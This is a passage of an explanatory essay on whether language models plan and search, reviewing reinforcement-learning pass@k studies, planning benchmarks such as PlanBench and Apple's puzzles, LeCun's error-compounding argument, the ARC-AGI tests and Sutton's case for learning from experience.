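None of these results shows that a network plans or searches internally. A model can also answer without writing out its steps because it remembers a similar problem or has learned a shortcut, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. The results do show that visible backtracking is a poor measure of how much a model searches. Late in its Countdown training, for example, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It still checked its attempts, trying one solution after another until it found the right one, but it didn't write out the checks.

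### New ability or better odds?

Reinforcement learning could help a model solve problems it previously couldn't, or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these effects by giving models many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests. They compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly on mathematics.

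With one attempt, the trained models were clearly better. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

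On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.02 per attempt, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 2% to 45%. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, the base model therefore solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. The trained model almost certainly solves the first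 problem but never the second, so its average is about 50%. The base model has the higher average when each problem gets 35 or more attempts.

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one chain reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

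The pattern is less uniform than their summary suggests. On MATH500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, although scores of 96 to 97% leave little room for a difference. Their evidence that the trained models' reasoning was already likely under the base model comes from only two problems. Pass@256 measures whether a model finds a solution within a practical number of attempts. It can't show that a solution was impossible before training, because a language model gives nearly every text a tiny probability.

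### The replies

By that practical definition, a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at simple steps it can already do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5) and would most likely fail 128 times in a row. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time, and eight attempts are usually enough.

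They tested this idea on artificial algebraic systems, so that models could not have memorised the answers. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained only on single operations and then attempted problems that combined two to five. The models learned to solve combinations they could not solve before, and their success rates correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96). Some individual skills got worse, however, which fits the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. The tasks are also unusually favourable to the argument because their steps are known in advance and combine in a fixed way. A difficult proof may depend on an idea the model hasn't practised in any form.

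Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, focused on questions that a model fails on every attempt, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and the smaller model learned from these before reinforcement learning resumed at a suitable difficulty. This raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

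This shows that a model can exceed its base model's limit, but much of the improvement may come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can solve more problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions. They attributed that gain to the new ways of reasoning in those solutions, and the 20 problems in each round may have had a similar but smaller effect.

Longer training might also help without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite work in which prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. In the table above, longer training had the opposite effect, but that run lasted only 450 steps and used about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number R1-Zero learned from. Yue and colleagues also found that sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 slightly improved results at large numbers of attempts.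 They left open whether a model with much more training would eventually overtake the base model.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied which of a trained model's choices produce the improvement. They combined Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, comparing the two models' most likely tokens at every position. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and let the base model generate the token everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in a typical answer.

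On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.00%, the trained model 19.32%, and the base model with tokens borrowed from the trained model 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Later borrowed tokens added more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "wait" did not reproduce their effect. Using the base model's most probable token where the two models disagreed helped only a little, so the trained model had learned something useful about which token to choose at those points.

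At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. A model can therefore get most of the benefit of training without losing as much variety as it usually does. The result broadly supports the view that reinforcement learning directs abilities the base model already has. Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so the result doesn't show that training changed only 4% of what the model does. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's.

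It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Cai and Zhang's had at most 8 billion, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. A stronger base model will more often have at least one success in a group of 16, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. Longer training gives a model more time to combine skills, but also more time to lose variety. R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME doesn't settle the question, because it is a gain in pass@1, which would be expected under either account.

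### What the dispute means for outside search

Unlike AlphaZero, which learns from the better moves its search finds, a model trained with GRPO learns only from what it writes. Self-play in Go also gives even a beginner useful feedback, because someone wins every game, whereas a language model can fail all 16 attempts at a hard mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues add that a language model needs its earlier training to write anything sensible, because there are so many possible continuations. That training makes some success possible, but it also keeps the model close to familiar kinds of reasoning.

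If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, other solutions have to come from something else. Tree search during training is one candidate, and Wu and colleagues got a small gain from it, which suggests that it can help. But a model can also get its first success by learning from a few of a stronger model's solutions, or from easier problems that teach the necessary steps. When a good checker is available, sampling the base model many times without tree search recovers some of the solutions that training loses.

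If reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of simple ones, the case for added search is weaker, because each problem a model masters may help it solve harder ones. The experiments with algebraic systems make this plausible for problems whose steps the model can practise separately. If a problem needs an entirely unfamiliar idea, the model still has to come across that idea. This is a good reason for more exploration during training, but a trained model may not need a search program when it answers.

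## Are language models unable to plan without outside help?

Several well-known researchers think language models lack something that more training won't give them. They disagree about what it is, and a search program like AlphaGo's would supply only some of the things they say are missing.

### Planning tests

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argued that language models retrieve plans more than they work them out. A model that has read many plans can write a convincing new one without tracking whether each action will be possible when its turn comes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) added that models can't reliably check their own plans either, and proposed leaving that job to other programs. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a plan and outside checkers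 test it, for example by simulating each action. If a checker finds a fault, the model receives a description of it and tries again. A plan that passes sound checkers is certain to work, but the system still fails if the model never proposes a good one.

The group's main test is *PlanBench* (2022). Its best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *PlanBench* also includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, to test whether models depend on familiar words. It keeps the same rules but replaces the usual names with unrelated words, so that "attack" means picking up a block. The disguise doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which ignores what the names mean.

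In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave 600 small problems to o1-preview, the first public version of o1. It solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% in the disguised version and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised ones. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that had ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. The researchers accepted that o1 had moved from retrieval towards "approximate reasoning", but thought it still needed a checker.

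Newer models have surpassed these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems in eight domains, such as running elevators and delivering packages. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, compared with five in the original PlanBench set, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. The paper compared language models without tools to Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one track of a 2023 planning competition. Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per problem.

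| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's chains of thought show that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But the random names led it to solve only seven fewer problems in the four domains it didn't recognise, the same drop as in the four it did. It remained well behind Scorpion Maidu at planning for rovers (16 solved against 31) and at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes (15 against 22). *SokoBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models start making invalid moves even in very simple Sokoban problems once they are long enough.

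Whether an outside planner still helps depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four PlanBench domains when it worked with a planner, but did much worse alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the planner.

The claim that language models can't plan unaided is therefore no longer true, at least when someone has written down the rules and the goal. Kambhampati's argument for checking plans with a separate program has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validation program, and without one a user would struggle to tell a working plan of several hundred steps from a broken one. Conventional planners also use far less computation than language models. But a program that accepts or rejects finished plans does much less than AlphaGo's search, which also selected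 which moves to explore.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple reported a similar weakness in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

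Reasoning models did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones, at around eight to ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi and mostly from three pairs in River Crossing. Beyond that point they wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were harder. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models failed because of the test's format. Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and listing them at five tokens per move would take about 164,000 tokens, more than the models could write. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Critics also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, since a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across.

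These objections apply to the largest puzzles, but not to the smallest ones that models failed. Eight disks take only 255 moves, and three pairs can cross in 11. The short program is also weak evidence of planning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a replication in which models again had trouble at about eight disks, but solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases. The number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty, because with a boat for four, any number can cross by repeating the same few trips.

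The Tower of Hanoi mostly tests careful execution, since a simple rule determines each move. Models have improved at that too. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, which is longer than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks.

### Do errors compound?

A long list of moves is the kind of output that best fits an argument by Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun's posts, collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), define e as the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

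(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001 and n is 10,000, this is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Better training might reduce e to 0.0001, which would raise the figure to 37%, but an answer ten times as long would bring it back to 0.005%. LeCun concludes that training can reduce the problem but never remove it.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.001, but all the errors fall in the hardest tenth of answers. The other nine-tenths are then entirely correct, however long they are.

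Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each token, and once it has gone wrong, gets back on track with probability r at each token. In a long text, the chance that it is on track at the end settles at

r / (e + r)

With e at 0.001 and r at 0.01, that is about 91% and no longer depends on length. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* also argues from experience that writing out the reasoning makes a correct final answer more likely, which couldn't happen if each extra token only added risk.

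A model can abandon a bad idea in its chain of thought before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes it do this more often. LeCun's formula therefore describes chain-of-thought reasoning poorly, provided that the model detects its mistakes. The formula fits a list of Tower of Hanoi moves reasonably well, because a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

LeCun's alternative is to plan with a learned model of the world. Such a system would turn what it observes into an abstract state s and learn a function f that predicts how an action a changes it:

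s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

To plan, the system would try out sequences of actions in this model and look for one whose final state comes closest to the goal. It would carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again. LeCun doubts that a system can learn an accurate f from text alone, and wants it to learn largely from video and other sensory data. This is still search, so LeCun agrees with Hassabis that planning matters, but they differ on whether to build it on a language model.

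### Program search and the ARC tests

François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet prefers to search for a short program that reproduces all the examples, but the number of possible programs makes this difficult. With 100 building blocks, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a neural network narrows the choice to five plausible blocks at each step, only 3,125 remain, much as AlphaGo's policy narrows the choice of moves. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* adds that Chollet's proposed system would save useful program fragments in a growing library.

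In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet guessed that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, perhaps with an evaluator to guide it, somewhat as AlphaZero searches over moves. He regarded each chain as a kind of program in ordinary language, so if he was right about the search, o3 supported his theory. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, gave a simpler account. He described o1 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning and attributed o3 to more of the same training.

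The two accounts are partly compatible. The high-compute setting took 1,024 samples per task instead of 6, so the system needed a way to choose among the answers, but a simple vote could do that without tree search. The extra samples added only 12 points to a score already far above GPT-4o's.

On ARC-AGI-2, outside search gave models a temporary lead. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that the defining theme of 2025 was the "refinement loop", which improves a candidate program for each task over many rounds. In April 2026 IntuitionLabs listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% alone and 95.1% with an evolutionary search from the company Imbue, though its table mixes results from different test conditions. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% without Imbue's program, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

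ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what LeCun has in mind. Its simple games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game works and plan. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Sometimes they settled on a mistaken idea and never gave it up, which is the kind of failure LeCun's formula assumes.

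Explicit search worked first, at least on the public games. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's *Tycho* (2026) has a language model write a program that encodes the game's rules. The system tests whether this program reproduces everything seen so far, then uses it to search for a sequence of actions that finishes the level. It scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

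Less than two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, with only its own notes to help it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under the same conditions. Astra reached 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, so the outside help that raised its score was memory, with no search program added.

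ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model recorded each game's rules and its own plans in a compact notation. In the version with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't finding solutions by blindly trying moves. It may still have searched extensively before each move, since outsiders can't see its hidden reasoning or rule out that OpenAI runs several attempts at once. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote its own search algorithms and planners for the games, so search was still useful, but nobody had to build it in.

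Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a broader case for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. The rule "if A and B, then A" holds whatever A and B stand for, and a logic program applies it without exception. A neural network has to learn the rule from examples and may not extend it to unfamiliar ones. The essay *The probability that artificial general intelligence will be …* gives an old example in which GPT-3 denied that "the moon is made of green cheese" follows from that same statement and "cows chew cud". Jacob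 Browning and LeCun replied to Marcus that a network can learn to handle symbols without a separate built-in system.

AlphaGo supports Marcus's view, since its tree search is a symbolic program, and Hassabis has also called it a hybrid. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* shows that hybrids can also be good value. Their program has no neural network and solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. But Marcus also counts a model that writes and runs code as neurosymbolic. By that definition, most of today's agents are hybrids, and his view no longer implies that developers must add a search program themselves.

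### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat those built on human insight. He named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with scale. People who favour AlphaGo-style planning can point out that search is one of the two. Supporters of language models can reply that the models learn nearly everything from data, and that longer chains of thought already turn extra computation into better answers. Sutton doesn't say in the essay whether the search has to happen in a separate program.

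Sutton is not satisfied with either reading. *The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience* summarises his view that language models learn what people say rather than which actions work. He argues that they predict text but not the consequences of their actions, and that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't involve changing the world. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes a video he uses to illustrate this, in which an infant examining toys gains new knowledge by trying things.

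In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, predict that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience. They want agents that keep learning over long periods and are rewarded based on measurable effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of their answers. They also worry that a system trained to reason like people inherits their mistakes. For example, a model trained on ideas from several centuries ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and never reached quantum mechanics.

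More search would not fix a system's wrong predictions about what its actions will do. AlphaGo's search worked because the program could compute exactly which position followed each move. A system that plans a chemical synthesis may be wrong about how two compounds react. An experiment could correct that mistake, but searching a thousand times as many plans would only find the one that looks best given the same wrong prediction.

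Sutton's criticism fits base models better than reasoning models. R1-Zero learned from millions of its own attempts, which a checker scored to provide the reward, and Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them. But Astra kept what it learned in notes and stored reasoning, and its network didn't change. A system that learned continually would also update its network, so it would get better at later tasks without rereading its notes.

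Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no pre-training or imitation, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. This applies AlphaZero's method to everything, but an agent that starts with no knowledge of science may never succeed by chance, which would leave it with no success to learn from.

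A less radical version already has some support. In November 2026 the start-up Induction Labs reported that a model trained on experience it had found for itself beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026). This is only one benchmark, and OpenAI had released stronger models by then. A command line also shows the result of most actions within seconds, so learning from experience is far easier there than in a chemistry laboratory.
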